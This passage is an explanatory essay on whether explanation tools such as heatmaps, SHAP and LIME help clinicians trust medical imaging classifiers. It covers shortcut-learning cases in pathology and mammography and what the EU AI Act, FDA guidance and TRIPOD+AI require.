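Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations are useful for examining a model's general behaviour but not for decisions about one patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case and fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended validating models thoroughly instead.

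An auditor who examines hundreds of explanations can see whether a classifier repeatedly relies on an odd feature, compare correct predictions with incorrect ones and test any suspicion on new data. A clinician lacks these advantages and usually has one chart, an unknown diagnosis and little time.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images. A doctor cannot tell from a highlighted region what the network recognised there, but can judge whether a feature with a clear meaning, such as glucose, is a plausible reason. Doctors already weigh conflicting test results, and they can weigh an explanation alongside them. Cinà and colleagues also argue that checks on single patients can uncover problems that affect many others, so the two uses are not entirely separate.

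This reply is persuasive about catching errors in a patient's data, such as the badly drawn nucleus, but less so about trusting a score. A pathologist can confirm that the nuclei are large but cannot judge whether +1.70 is the right attribution. Clear feature names also help only those who understand them, and even researchers have mistaken "worst radius" for the size of the tumour.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that explaining an output does not justify believing it. They suggest that doctors can still use explanations to help justify their own decisions, together with information about how developers built the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. They also cite a study in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than AI output alone did. This is a real benefit, but most of the experiments described earlier found little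 or none.

When a SHAP chart is combined with information about the model's reliability, the reliability information provides most of the justification for acting on a score. A doctor could defend acting on a score of 0.95 with good evidence of calibration in local patients and no SHAP chart, but would have a much weaker case with the chart alone.

### Explanations that exposed an irrelevant cue

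Auditing has produced some clear successes. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers found the problem because the model consisted of rules they could read.

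For example, Hägele and colleagues trained a network on 2,116 small images of breast tissue, each labelled as cancerous or healthy according to the cell at its centre. They skipped the common training step of shifting the images around, to strengthen any bias towards the centre. The network did well on test images with the same layout but sometimes missed cancer away from the centre of an image.

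Heatmaps showed that this happened because the network relied mainly on the centre. The researchers made them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to individual pixels. A network trained on randomly positioned crops relied on the image more evenly, and its AUC improved by about 5%.

They also planted a cue, a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels, in the corner of every cancer image. The resulting network classified 100% of the test images correctly, but the heatmaps showed that it was using the square, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

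Both tests favoured the heatmaps, because the researchers knew what to look for and had created or strengthened the bias themselves. The tests also used neither SHAP nor LIME. With 50 equal superpixels on a 200-pixel image, the smallest area LIME could have highlighted would have been about 30 times the size of the planted square. An auditor using LIME might have noticed that the corner mattered without seeing why.

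### Cues that a heatmap may miss

Mammography has similar problems, but researchers have found some important ones without explanation tools. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) studied the view markers that label a mammogram's side and angle. They removed the breast from every image and trained a network on the markers alone. The network still reached an AUC of 0.691 on American mammograms but did little better than guessing on British ones (0.542).

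In the American training data, 2.6% of images without markers came from cancer cases, compared with 1.2% of images with markers. The absence of a marker was therefore a clue to cancer, but a heatmap could have shown this only by highlighting empty background, which an auditor might easily dismiss as noise.

The source of an image was also a clue to whether the patient had cancer. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British screening examinations in the test set but only 0.9% of the American ones, because the British collection was designed to include more cancers. The network gave British images higher scores, whether or not they showed cancer.

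| Training | AUC, both countries combined | AUC, American images | AUC, British images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Cancers and non-cancers sampled equally from both countries | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |

With the original training, the combined AUC was higher than the AUC for either country alone because telling the two collections apart raised the combined score. Balanced training lowered the combined AUC but improved detection within each country. Tsue and colleagues found the problem by comparing cancer rates and scores between groups of images.

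A difference in the overall appearance of the images has no particular location, so the heatmap for a network that relies on it could spread over the breast and look reasonable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that networks can use cues that people cannot see, including some that reveal a patient's race. Even if every heatmap looks reasonable, the network may still be using irrelevant cues, so an audit also needs separate results for each hospital, scanner and patient group.

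### What the law and reporting guidance ask for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must also describe its purpose, accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly. It mentions interpretation tools without naming any, and the Act does not require SHAP or LIME. In the version adopted in 2024, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027.

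The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, so a diagnostic classifier is not covered just because it is a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note, and added principles on transparency in 2024. Under the 2024 guidance, developers should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that information is available. The guidance does not prescribe an explanation method. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the FDA's action plan for AI software and Europe's data protection law as emphasising transparency,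 documentation and human oversight.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Researchers use it to report where their data came from, how they built the model and how they measured its performance, including calibration. It does not require SHAP or LIME, and a paper could include a SHAP plot and still omit much of what is on the checklist.
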